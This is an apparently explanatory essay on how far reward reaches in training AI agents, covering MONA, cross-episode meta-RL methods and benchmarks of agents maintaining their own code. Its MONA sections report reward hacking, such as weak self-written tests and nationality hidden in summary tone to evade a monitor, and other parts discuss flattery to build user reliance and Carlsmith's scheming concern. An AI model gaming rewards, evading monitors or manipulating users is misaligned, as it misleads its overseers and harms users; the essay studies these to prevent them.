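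A critic can also carry reward across a boundary if the trainer treats midnight as a truncation and bootstraps from the next day's estimated value. Once the critic has learned that a day that follows cooperation is worth ten points more, cooperation is the better choice at any discount factor above 0.1. Bootstrapping is correct if the developer wants the agent to take the next day's reward into account; otherwise it leaks reward from one day into another.

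Reused runs can have a similar effect. Suppose a trainer stores equal numbers of days from two old versions of the agent, one that cooperated 90% of the time and one that cooperated 10%. Judging each day only by its own reward, the trainer keeps the days that earned at least ten points and trains the agent to imitate them. The agent cooperated on half of the stored days but on 82% of the kept days, because most of those came from the cooperative version.

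The reward can reach furthest when developers select between complete agents. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, after which the developer keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do better in the last would have an advantage, even if each of its ordinary updates covered only one game. Choosing between checkpoints or hyperparameter settings can create the same pressure if developers test each candidate in an environment that its own earlier actions have shaped. Testing every candidate in a fresh environment avoids this. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to exert much weaker pressure than direct updates in many cases.

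Training can reward a language model for looking ahead even if the developer calls each token an episode. In a transformer, the network design behind most language models, later predictions use the internal results computed for earlier tokens. Training therefore encourages the model to compute things at one token that will help with later ones.

After this inspection, the developer can put the +1 or +10 choice into a small environment and run it through the real training code, with the same resets, data storage and selection rules. If the agent learns to cooperate, the reward reaches past the boundary. Defection is weaker evidence that the reward stops there, because the agent may not have trained long enough to find the incentive. Running the test with several random seeds is important because some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents cooperated and others defected.

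### Why a longer reach can reward gaining influence

A short reach has a safety benefit. If later rewards can't affect the update, training gives the agent no incentive to work now toward influence that would increase its reward only later. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) works through this argument for an AI system that can only give advice.

In each round, the adviser either answers as helpfully as it can or cultivates reliance, for example by flattering the user. Cultivating reliance lowers the adviser's approval by $c$ in that round but raises $\varepsilon$, the fraction of advice the user follows, by $\eta(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the strength of cultivation. A more reliant user questions the advice less and rates it higher, which adds $\alpha\varepsilon$ to the adviser's approval in every round.

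Consider a session of $\tau$ rounds with a user who starts with no reliance, and suppose reliance doesn't fade during the session. Cultivating in the first round raises approval by $\alpha\eta$ in each of the remaining $\tau - 1$ rounds. With a discount factor of 1, this pays if

$$(\tau - 1)\,\alpha\eta > c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau > 1 + \frac{c}{\alpha\eta}.$$

Cultivating later is worth less, because fewer rounds remain and any earlier cultivation has left less room for reliance to grow. If it doesn't pay in the first round, it never pays. With discounting, the condition becomes

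$$\alpha\eta\left(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1}\right) > c .$$

Oberman's example uses $\alpha = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. In a 15-round session, the first cultivation brings in about 0.097, less than the 0.1 it subtracts. In a 16-round session it brings in about 0.102, so the adviser's best policy includes cultivation. Agent training often uses no discounting, in which case cultivation would already be worthwhile in a 12-round session. If it were also five times as effective, it would be worthwhile in a four-round session.

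These thresholds depend entirely on the assumed numbers, which a developer is unlikely to know for real users. The more useful result is that the same reward can favor honest answers in short sessions and flattery in long ones, so a safety test with short conversations could miss the flattery.

In Oberman's model, ending the session also returns the user's reliance to its starting level, but wiping the adviser's memory might not reset a real person's reliance. If reliance persists but later approval never enters the update, the adviser still has no incentive to build reliance for later sessions. But a user who arrives with a lot of trust can be badly misled in one session. A reset also doesn't undo decisions the user has already made or restore skills they have lost through disuse. Oberman also considers a fixed cap on influence. This limits how much control the user can lose to the adviser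 in the future, but the adviser may still have a reason to push influence up to the cap.

### MONA and the overseer's forecast

An agent trained only on immediate reward would be poor at most long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety benefit by having an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the team worked at Google DeepMind. The trainer chooses the policy that maximizes

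$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

at each step. Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. No reward from a later step enters the update for this one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent therefore has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control them all.

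The MONA experiments tested for multi-step reward hacking, where an early action helps the agent earn reward later in a way the developer doesn't want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid tests and another for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the second reward easy to earn. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA agent got the same rewards at each step, but the reward for the code didn't affect the update for the tests. It earned less measured reward and wrote better code.

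In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application, then decided on the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

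The safety benefit depends on the overseer making a real forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and checking the result, the hidden code came back, and the agent's summaries led the frozen model to use nationality too. Jia and colleagues' step rewards carry the same risk if the trainer estimates them by letting another policy finish the task, because they can then credit steps that set up a hack.

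An agent trained with a forecasting overseer won't learn a strong move if the overseer can't see its value, as might happen with move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The agent can also cheat within a single step, for example by writing code that hard-codes the expected test outputs or by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

The developer can choose a horizon between the two extremes by counting actual rewards for a few steps and using approval after that. Farquhar and colleagues tried different horizons in a small gridworld, where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could block a camera with a box and be rewarded twice. Longer horizons made this hack more likely. When forecasts were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very noisy forecasts, some horizons gave good performance without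 the hack.

The language-model experiments had only two steps per episode, so they provide little evidence about a 200-step repair. Farquhar and colleagues also advised against using MONA for the agents of early 2025, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct those agents' hacks. Agents have become much more capable since then, which weakens that argument.

### What the agent loses with a short reach

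Some useful work consists mainly of managing delayed consequences. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces a simulated food wholesaler in which an agent buys stock for 90 days. The agent starts a new conversation each morning with only its notes and the business records from earlier days, and it gets a single grade at the end. In some versions, customers who receive short deliveries reduce their orders over the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, the wholesaler has lost two-thirds of their business.

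If a developer treated each morning as a separate episode and rewarded only that day's profit, the agent would learn to ignore this loss. Bansal and colleagues saw a related problem when they tried to train a model on daily scores for restocking individual items. The daily scores rose, but results over the 90 days got worse.

Frontier models also did poorly. Only three of 16 earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule, and none matched a scripted expert. For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of those quarters, the models connected the falling orders to their own short deliveries. In only 12 did they also protect all customers within three days of writing this down. Bansal and colleagues did not study how developers had trained these models, so a short reward horizon is only one possible cause.

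They then trained an open model with 27 billion parameters, starting from days saved from other models' runs. On a business it had not seen before, the model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8. The share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by $1,489, but with a standard error of $1,133 the gain could be due to chance, and the model still lost money on average. Protecting customers consistently also forced it to buy more emergency stock, because it hadn't learned to order enough in advance.

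An overseer's forecast can replace some of this experience. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and doesn't know how, but can recognize a good next step. An AI that cares only about immediate approval could still guide them there. He also thinks that much safety research, such as finding bugs or running short experiments, doesn't need agents with long-term goals. The approach fails when the overseer can't tell good steps from bad ones. For example, it is much harder to predict from one late delivery that a customer will stop ordering than to see that they have stopped.

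### Long-term goals from short episodes

A short reach also doesn't guarantee that the agent will have short-term goals. Carlsmith points out that an agent trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal can earn the same reward in training as getting as many as possible within each episode. He calls such goals beyond-episode goals. He is concerned about scheming, where an AI system behaves well in training to gain power later.

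Lengthening the episodes may make agents more likely to pursue goals that extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith suspects that agents trained on month-long episodes would get more practice reasoning about the distant future and might use that skill to pursue goals beyond the month. He calls part of this a hazy intuition and offers no experiments. Training still wouldn't directly reward such an agent for what happens after the month, and it would punish the agent for giving up reward within the month.

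Carlsmith says in his essay that training, by definition, puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything beyond the incentivized episode. A commenter objects that this definition identifies only which events cause the updates, and can't rule out that those updates encourage longer-term goals. For example, a developer with very good tools for inspecting a model's internals could reward it today for caring about next year. No event from next year would affect the update, but the purpose of the training would be to create a long-term goal. The commenter suggests the name "incentivizing episode" instead.

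Carlsmith acknowledges that it is natural to describe training in cases like this as direct pressure toward a longer-term goal, but he still counts the goal as beyond-episode because the later consequences themselves don't affect the update. The objection is right that tracing how far the reward reaches shows a developer only which consequences training can respond to. Finding out what the agent has learned to care about requires separate tests of its behavior.

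The same caution applies to MONA. An overseer with perfect forecasts could reward the same actions as ordinary long-horizon training, and an agent might learn to plan far ahead to predict what the overseer will approve. MONA's protection comes from the overseer refusing to approve plans that look harmful or make no sense.

### Choosing which consequences to reward

A developer can reward some later effects and leave out others. In the DeepChem modernization, the reward for changing the first module could include whether the fourth module's tests pass, since the agent would improve that result mainly by writing better code. The reward could leave out whether the maintainers ask for the same agent again, because the agent could make that more likely by writing code that only it can understand. Extending the reward is most useful when the later result measures the work itself, and riskiest when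 it measures how much the agent's supervisors trust it.

If the developer extends the reach, the reward for an episode must account for later results. Keeping the files from one attempt to the next isn't enough, as the policy-gradient calculation shows. The trainer can count rewards across linked attempts, as *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) does for repeated attempts at one task, or it can add a delayed or predicted result to the grade. If the developer keeps the reach short, the agent should start each episode from a clean state, and the trace should cover the critic, the stored runs and the choice of checkpoint as well as the reward formula.

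## Training over several linked attempts

To give early attempts credit for later success, a developer can group several linked episodes into one trial and count reward across all of them. The agent then has a reason to use its first attempt to find out, for example, which build command works in an unfamiliar code library, even if that attempt fails.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained agents this way in *RL²*. Each agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The researchers kept that state when an episode ended and cleared it only between trials, so the network could use it to remember earlier episodes in the same environment. The network learned from its total reward over the trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective favors exploring a new environment quickly, because what the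 agent learns early can raise its reward in the remaining episodes.

In one test, the agent had two episodes to find a target in the same maze. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 per step. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had seen. It occasionally forgot where the target was and searched again. These numbers come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly. Duan and colleagues didn't train a maze agent on single episodes for comparison, so the test doesn't show how much the trial-wide reward contributed.

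### How LaMer links attempts

Language models can keep this kind of memory as text. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, built a training method, LaMer, around written notes. A trial has up to three episodes:

1. The agent attempts the task. If it passes, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
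3. The environment returns to the same starting state, and the agent tries again with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context.
4. The trial ends when the agent passes or has failed three times.

The trainer then updates the model on both its actions and its reflections. A reflection earns credit from the attempts that follow it. For an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$, the return is

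$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)} .$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the ordinary return from that step to the end of the same attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The cross-episode discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ sets how heavily later attempts count. Setting it to 0 grades each attempt separately.

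Suppose the agent fails its first attempt and passes its second, a pass is worth 1, and rewards are discounted only between attempts. Every action in the second attempt has a return of 1. Every action in the first has a return equal to the discount factor, such as 0, 0.6 or 0.9.

That credit can change which approach the agent learns. Imagine two approaches to a task that allows two attempts. A direct approach passes 50% of first attempts, but it learns little from failure and passes only 20% of second attempts. A probing approach passes 40% of first attempts and 70% of second ones. Their expected returns from the start of the trial are:

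| Cross-episode discount | Direct approach | Probing approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The probing approach is better at any discount above about 0.31. A pass on the first attempt is still worth the most, so the agent gains nothing by failing on purpose.

### LaMer against single-attempt training

Jiang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B in three environments. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, MineSweeper had three hidden mines on a 6×6 board, and WebShop is the simulated shop. They compared LaMer with GiGPO, which credits actions by comparing them at shared states. LaMer used the same update method, so the main differences were the linked attempts, the notes and the cross-episode reward. Each update used 24 separate runs per task for GiGPO and eight trials of up to three runs for LaMer.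 The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved within one, two and three attempts:

| Environment | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
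| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

After failing a first attempt at MineSweeper, the LaMer agent passed the second about 40% of the time, and the GiGPO agent about 6%. The rates were 52% and 5% on WebShop, and 17% and 3% on Sokoban.

The GiGPO agent gained very little from extra attempts at MineSweeper, because when it failed a board once, it nearly always failed again. It solved only 55.1% of boards within three attempts. If it had an independent 52% chance on each attempt, it would have solved 89%.

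Per-episode grading favors whatever approach is most likely to pass the current attempt. In MineSweeper, a failure that reveals where a mine is earns the same zero as a failure that reveals nothing, so training gives the agent no incentive to prefer the informative one or to keep a second approach in reserve. The cross-episode return rewards both. On MineSweeper and WebShop, the LaMer agent did worse on its first attempt and much better by its second.

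Sokoban fits this explanation too. The agent can see the entire puzzle from the start, so it has no reason to sacrifice an attempt to find hidden information, and LaMer's first-attempt success was no lower than GiGPO's.

LaMer also did better than single-attempt training on unfamiliar kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. The LaMer agent succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for single-attempt training, and on 50.2% of tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%.

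Training with LaMer took about twice as long, because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another, while separate attempts can run in parallel. Linking attempts also doesn't by itself make passes more common. If the notes don't help, the chance that every attempt fails is the same for eight trials of three attempts as for 24 separate attempts, so a task that the agent almost never passes still provides almost no signal.

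### What else could explain the gap

The GiGPO agent in the table had no notes from its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of notes, its success within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper but fell to 74.0% on WebShop. Access to notes at test time therefore explains about a third of LaMer's lead on Sokoban, a quarter of it on MineSweeper and none of it on WebShop.

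That agent had never practised using notes, though. A better control would train an agent with notes and reflections but give its early attempts no credit for later success. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports this control for MR-Search, an agent that answers a question using a search tool, reflects, and then searches and answers again. With a 7-billion-parameter model, MR-Search answered 46.0% of questions correctly on average across seven question sets. With the cross-episode discount set to 0, which removes that credit, it answered 43.8%.

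Search-R1, a search agent trained on single attempts, scored 42.1% in one of the paper's comparisons and 43.5% in another. Credit for later attempts accounts for 2.2 points, more than half of MR-Search's gain over either score. This is the most direct evidence that the reward rule itself matters, but the effect is small compared with LaMer's lead, part of which may come from practice with notes.

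LaMer's lower first-attempt success is weaker evidence of deliberate exploration than it looks, because the agent might just have had less practice at starting without notes. Only eight of its training runs per task start that way, compared with all 24 of GiGPO's. With another model, Llama3.1-8B, LaMer had higher first-attempt success than GiGPO on both MineSweeper (47.7% vs. 39.1%) and Sokoban (17.6% vs. 5.9%). The improvement between attempts appeared with both models, so it is the more dependable result.

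Some of that improvement may come from variety rather than learning. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer agents produced more varied runs than agents trained on single attempts. An agent that merely tries something different each time would also do better over three attempts. Testing the LaMer agent three times without its notes would separate the two effects.

### Choosing the notes and the discount

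The form of the notes made a large difference. Jiang and colleagues trained agents that carried over only the record of earlier attempts, only the reflections, or both. The table shows success within three attempts:

| Carried into the next attempt | Sokoban (%) | MineSweeper (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
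| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone worked best in every environment, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. On Sokoban, the agent with only the raw record did worse than the GiGPO agent without memory, which solved 44.1% of puzzles. The cross-episode reward did not help there without usable notes.

Short notes also save context, but leaving out the record of earlier attempts can hurt performance. When Xiao and colleagues kept only the most recent attempt instead of all earlier ones, scores fell on seven of eight question sets.

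The best discount depended on the environment. A value of 0.6 gave the highest success within three attempts on Sokoban and WebShop, and 0.9 did so on MineSweeper, where an early attempt can reveal a lot about the board. The choice should also depend on how a failed attempt affects the user. A high discount makes sense if a repair agent can run its patch against the user's tests and try again. But if the user sees only the first patch, each attempt should be graded separately, because a later success doesn't help the user.

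### Rewarding improvement, or only the later attempts

LaMer's rule still favors early success. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, wanted the agent to do well by the end of the trial, so they rewarded each attempt for its improvement over the previous one. If $R_n$ is the score of attempt $n$ and $R_0 = 0$, the rewards over a trial add up to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(R_n - R_{n-1}) = R_N .$$

In the total, every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so only the last score remains. An agent therefore can't raise the total by failing first to leave room for improvement.

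Yang and colleagues trained with a cross-episode discount of 0.6, however, and then the scores no longer cancel completely. If the trainer discounts each reward once, as LaMer does, the total for three attempts is

$$R_1 + 0.6(R_2 - R_1) + 0.36(R_3 - R_2) = 0.4R_1 + 0.24R_2 + 0.36R_3 .$$

The first attempt then counts slightly more than the last. (As printed, the paper's formula adds up the full returns of later attempts, which would count the third attempt's improvement twice and raise the weight of the last score to 0.72.)

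MAGE agents improved over repeated attempts. On Sokoban, their success rate rose from 40.6% after the first attempt to 77.3% by the end of testing, compared with 71.9% for GiGPO and 68.8% for LaMer. On WebShop, it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt. Yang and colleagues also tested MAGE with a reward that sums scores, as LaMer's does. This version reached 89.8% on ALFWorld, close to MAGE's 91.4%, but on WebShop it improved by only about 0.8 points over the attempts.

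The WebShop result conflicts with the LaMer experiments, where the same base model improved by 21 points over three attempts with a summed reward. The two teams used different settings. For example, Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting and gave failures a negative score. Because the summed reward can work on WebShop, the comparison doesn't establish that rewarding improvement is better in general.

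Xiao and colleagues tried a more drastic rule for MR-Search. They gave the first two of four attempts no reward of their own, so they earned credit only through the last two. This raised the score from 41.3% to 43.2% on ASearcher, a set of questions that need long searches, but lowered it on all seven other question sets. Not rewarding early answers directly seems to help when a question needs a lot of exploration, but otherwise it discards useful feedback.

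MR-Search also differs from LaMer in what the agent knows between attempts. In tests, the agent gets no feedback on whether its answer was right, so it can't stop once it succeeds and must decide for itself whether to revise the answer or keep it.

### Counting successes on unfamiliar games

ORBIT, the method in the February 2026 study *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, uses a simpler reward, the number of successes in three attempts. The agent makes all three attempts even if the first succeeds. It keeps the whole transcript in its context and has no separate reflection step.

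The rules can rank the same trials differently. Here is the total reward, counted from the first attempt, for two trials that each contain two passes:

| Reward rule | Pass, pass, fail | Fail, pass, pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores, discount 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| Number of passes | 2 | 2 |
| Improvement, no discount | 0 | 1 |
| No reward for the first attempt | 1 | 2 |

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two games that it had not trained on. In Maze, the agent sees only the neighboring cells. In Mastermind, it has three guesses per attempt to find a three-digit code. There are 120 possible codes, so one attempt rarely gives it enough information, but the code stays the same for all three attempts. These were the success rates on the third attempt:

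| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single attempts | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Because both games were new, memorized solutions can't explain the gains. On Mastermind, a task that depends on earlier attempts, the agent trained on single attempts did slightly worse than the untrained model. The evidence that ORBIT improves exploration is less clear. In second attempts after a failure, the ORBIT agent visited an average of 4.69 new states, compared with 4.11 for the agent trained on single attempts and 1.64 for the untrained model. Single-attempt training therefore produced most of the increase in exploration, and the ORBIT agent's advantage may come more from how well it used what it found.

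ORBIT applies GRPO to the trial as a whole, so every action in all three attempts gets the same advantage. It also penalizes length, because the trainer cuts off any trial that exceeds 32,000 tokens and gives it zero reward, even if the agent had already passed an attempt. Linking attempts makes the training unit longer, so a trial can have the same problems as a long run.

### Linking different tasks

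*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a sequence of different tasks in one environment, which is closer to how people use a long-running agent. After each task, the agent updates a short written hint for the next one. Each episode's return is the average reward of the current and later tasks, and the trainer compares it with the returns of other trials at the same position in the sequence. Writing a hint earns only a small reward for correct formatting, so most of its credit comes from later tasks.

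In one environment, the agent uses four buttons, A to D, to cross a grid with holes. It isn't told which direction each button moves it, and the directions differ between environments. An agent with holes on three sides has a 75% chance of falling in on its first move, however well it plans. Training an 8-billion-parameter model raised success on the first task from about 18% to 45%, and on the fourth from 28% to 76%. Most of the agent's gain after the first task depended on finding out what the buttons do and writing it down.

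Chen and colleagues report that in their early experiments, training on one summed reward for the whole sequence, as ORBIT does, didn't work in this environment. It did work for ORBIT with trials of three short attempts, so finer credit may matter more as trials get longer.

They also point out that linked training adds little when the agent can solve every task from scratch, because it may then ignore the hint. In a simulated command-line environment that the agent had not trained on, success was no higher on later tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks were largely unrelated. Before building linked trials, a developer can check whether a good hand-written note from one attempt helps an agent with the next. If it doesn't, the agent would gain little from learning to write one.

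### Only the memory carries over

In all of these experiments, the environment resets between attempts or tasks, and only the agent's memory, transcript or notes carry over. The mines stay in the same cells and the buttons keep their meanings, but the reset erases any changes the agent made to the board or grid. A careless first attempt therefore can't damage the starting point of the second, though it may waste a chance to learn.

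In the DeepChem modernization, by contrast, a careless change to the first module would still be there when the agent reached the fourth. A cross-episode return could attribute the resulting failure to that change, which would extend the incentivized episode to the whole trial. But these experiments don't show that an agent can learn to avoid such damage, because it can't occur in their environments.

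Persistent files would also make training harder, because second attempts in different trials would start from different code. Their scores would then reflect both the quality of the second attempt and the code the first one left behind. The trainer would need more trials to separate these effects, or a way to start several second attempts from the same saved files.

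## Grading work whose results appear outside the episode

In the linked attempts described so far, a reset erases whatever the agent did to its environment. Outside training, the work stays where the agent left it, and a grade at the end of the episode can miss its results in three ways:

- The result arrives after grading. The agent's DeepChem patch passes its test on Monday, and on Friday a user reports that it gives the wrong shape for another kind of dataset. The fault was there on Monday, but nobody knew.
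- The changed state carries over into later sessions. The next session starts from the code or the memory file that this one left. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a simulated startup, the agent sees only its last 20 turns, so if it doesn't write down which clients are hostile, it repeats costly mistakes with them.
- Other people or systems change the state in the meantime. A colleague rewrites the module, or a competitor cuts its prices. The simulated marketplace in *Business Arena* (2026) keeps changing whether or not the agent acts.

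If information about the results arrives after the episode ends, the trainer has to wait for it or forecast it. The trainer also has to assign credit across sessions when the agent changes state that persists between them. If others change that state too, the trainer has to separate the agent's effect from theirs.

### A shortcut that passes today

Suppose an agent can fix a bug with a shortcut or with careful work. The shortcut is more likely to pass today's tests, but it leaves code that makes each of the next five sessions harder:

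| Approach | Pass rate now | Pass rate in each later session | Expected passes in six sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 0.70 | 4.45 |
| Careful work | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.40 |

If the trainer grades each session separately, the shortcut scores 0.05 higher, so the agent learns to take it. Over six sessions, however, that choice reduces the total score by almost one full pass.

Training on the later sessions doesn't correct this, because grading each session separately doesn't penalize the edit that caused the damage.

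Even a little credit for later sessions would reverse the preference. Careful work scores higher if the next session alone has a weight above 0.25, or if each of the five has a weight above 0.05. It is difficult to measure the later results and trace them to the right edit.

### Agents working on their own earlier code

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured how agents' own changes affect their later work. They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python repositories. Each agent attempted every later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own earlier changes. Across five coding systems and two models, agents solved 5.6 points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code. On the first task of each sequence,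 where both versions start from identical code, the own-code runs scored 1.8 points higher, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the later drop.

Nearly all of the damage came from code that already failed tests from earlier tasks. The table shows how often the new task's tests and all the earlier ones passed at the end:

| Agent's own starting code | Later tasks | From developers' code (%) | From agent's own code (%) |
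|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 |

This counts against the example of the shortcut that passes its tests and still does harm. In these sequences, agent code that passed the earlier tests was as good a starting point as the developers' code. The harmful changes had either failed their own tests, which a pass/fail grade already penalizes, or broken earlier tests, which the developer training the agent can add to the grade. Adding those tests takes much less compute than running later sessions, so it is the first thing to try. But the sequences are short and the median developer patch changes only 17 lines, so damage that builds up slowly might not show up in the study.

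*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger changes and longer sequences, with 98 development goals across seven repositories and between 9 and 23 goals in each. The score combines how much new functionality the agent completes with how little existing functionality it breaks. Agents scored above 80% when each goal started from the developers' code, but the best agent scored only 38.0% when it had to build on its own earlier code. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate, while the functions they broke accumulated. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current agents may do better.

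Both studies show a weakness in existing agents, but neither shows that training caused it. Deng and colleagues found that GPT 5.2 scored 23.3%, while GPT 5.2-Codex, the version specialized for coding, scored 13.5%. They suggest that optimizing a model for isolated coding tasks may not help it maintain a codebase, though the two models may differ in many other ways.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write 36 programs from scratch and extend them over 196 checkpoints. The best agent passed all current and earlier tests at 14.8% of the checkpoints. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complex. Prompts that asked for better code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline. These results again show a weakness in the agents. Without a comparison in which agents start from clean code, it isn't clear how much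 of their failure came from bad code and how much from harder requirements. Pan and colleagues found that none of six properties of an agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted failure on a task that the agent could solve when it started from the developers' code.

### Simulating the wait

One remedy is to simulate the delay within the episode, so that late results arrive before grading. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao et al., 2026) simulates an online shop for 365 days and lets the agent act every 12 hours. Refunds and bad reviews appear well after each sale. At the end of the year, the simulator stops new orders but lets open ones settle before it calculates the shop's net assets. Without this settlement period, the agent could gain by selling unreliable products in the last week.

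The best of the 16 combinations of eight models and two agent frameworks ended with an average of 59,460 yuan. Three people who had never run an online shop averaged 217,610 yuan. Across the eight models, net assets were 53% higher with one framework than with the other.

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, simulate a software startup for 500 days, with $1 million in starting cash. Only three of 16 models finished above that balance even in their best run. The highest result was $12.6 million, from Claude Fable 5, compared with $15.8 million for a program that follows simple fixed rules. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, which keeps raising customers' expectations, the task became much easier for the one model they tested. In a 50-day version, no model finished above its starting balance, so the long horizon is not the only obstacle. (A new company spends money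 before it earns any, so 50 days may be too short for anyone to make a profit.)

Neither study trained its agents, so these results also show weaknesses rather than training effects. Bansal and colleagues' simulated food wholesaler provides some evidence that training on simulated delays can reduce an agent's losses.

Simulation turns a delayed result into a very long episode, so it brings the weak signal and unfinished runs of other long episodes. It is also expensive: the best Claude Fable 5 run in *CEO-Bench* cost $265 at API prices, so a group of eight such runs would cost more than $2,100. The agent can also learn the simulator's mistakes. Chen and colleagues criticize Vending-Bench, an earlier simulated business, because a language model plays the supplier and can reward unrealistic promises. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes its successor, which adds adversarial suppliers and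 averages five simulated years per model.

### Holding the grade until the result is known

A developer can also wait for the real result instead of building a simulator, but the policy keeps changing during the wait. If the trainer updates the policy every hour and a bug report takes two weeks to arrive, the run is 336 updates old when it is graded. Training on it directly then has the same problems as training on any other outdated run. Missing results are also hard to interpret, because a patch without bug reports may be correct or may sit in a function that nobody uses.

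Noise also grows with the wait. Suppose that after each later session, there is a 50% chance that a colleague rewrites the code affected by the shortcut, which ends the damage. The expected drop in the pass rate then halves from one session to the next. The last column shows how many pairs of runs, one with the shortcut and one with careful work, the trainer would need for the difference to be twice its standard error:

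| Sessions after the edit | Drop from the shortcut (points) | Pairs of runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 5 | about 350 |
| 4 | 2.5 | about 1,280 |
| 5 | 1.25 | about 4,860 |

The real numbers would be higher, because changed requirements, other people's bugs and server faults also affect whether a session passes. In this example, the first two sessions contain 77% of the total damage, so grading after those two sessions captures most of the effect and avoids the noisiest results.

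Pairing reduces the noise further. Pan and colleagues compared results on the same later task starting from two versions of the code, so the task's difficulty affected both results equally. A trainer can do the same by saving a copy of the code before the edit, but must then run every later task more than once.

### Charging later results to earlier edits and notes

When state persists, the trainer can add later sessions' results to the reward for earlier work. *No Reset* (2026) tests this with sequential reinforcement learning, or Seq-RL. Training resumes from a saved session of 100,000 tokens and gives the agent six tasks in sequence. The reward for each task includes its own result and the results of later tasks. On all three test sets, the resulting agent did better on sequences of tasks than one trained on the same tasks in isolation.

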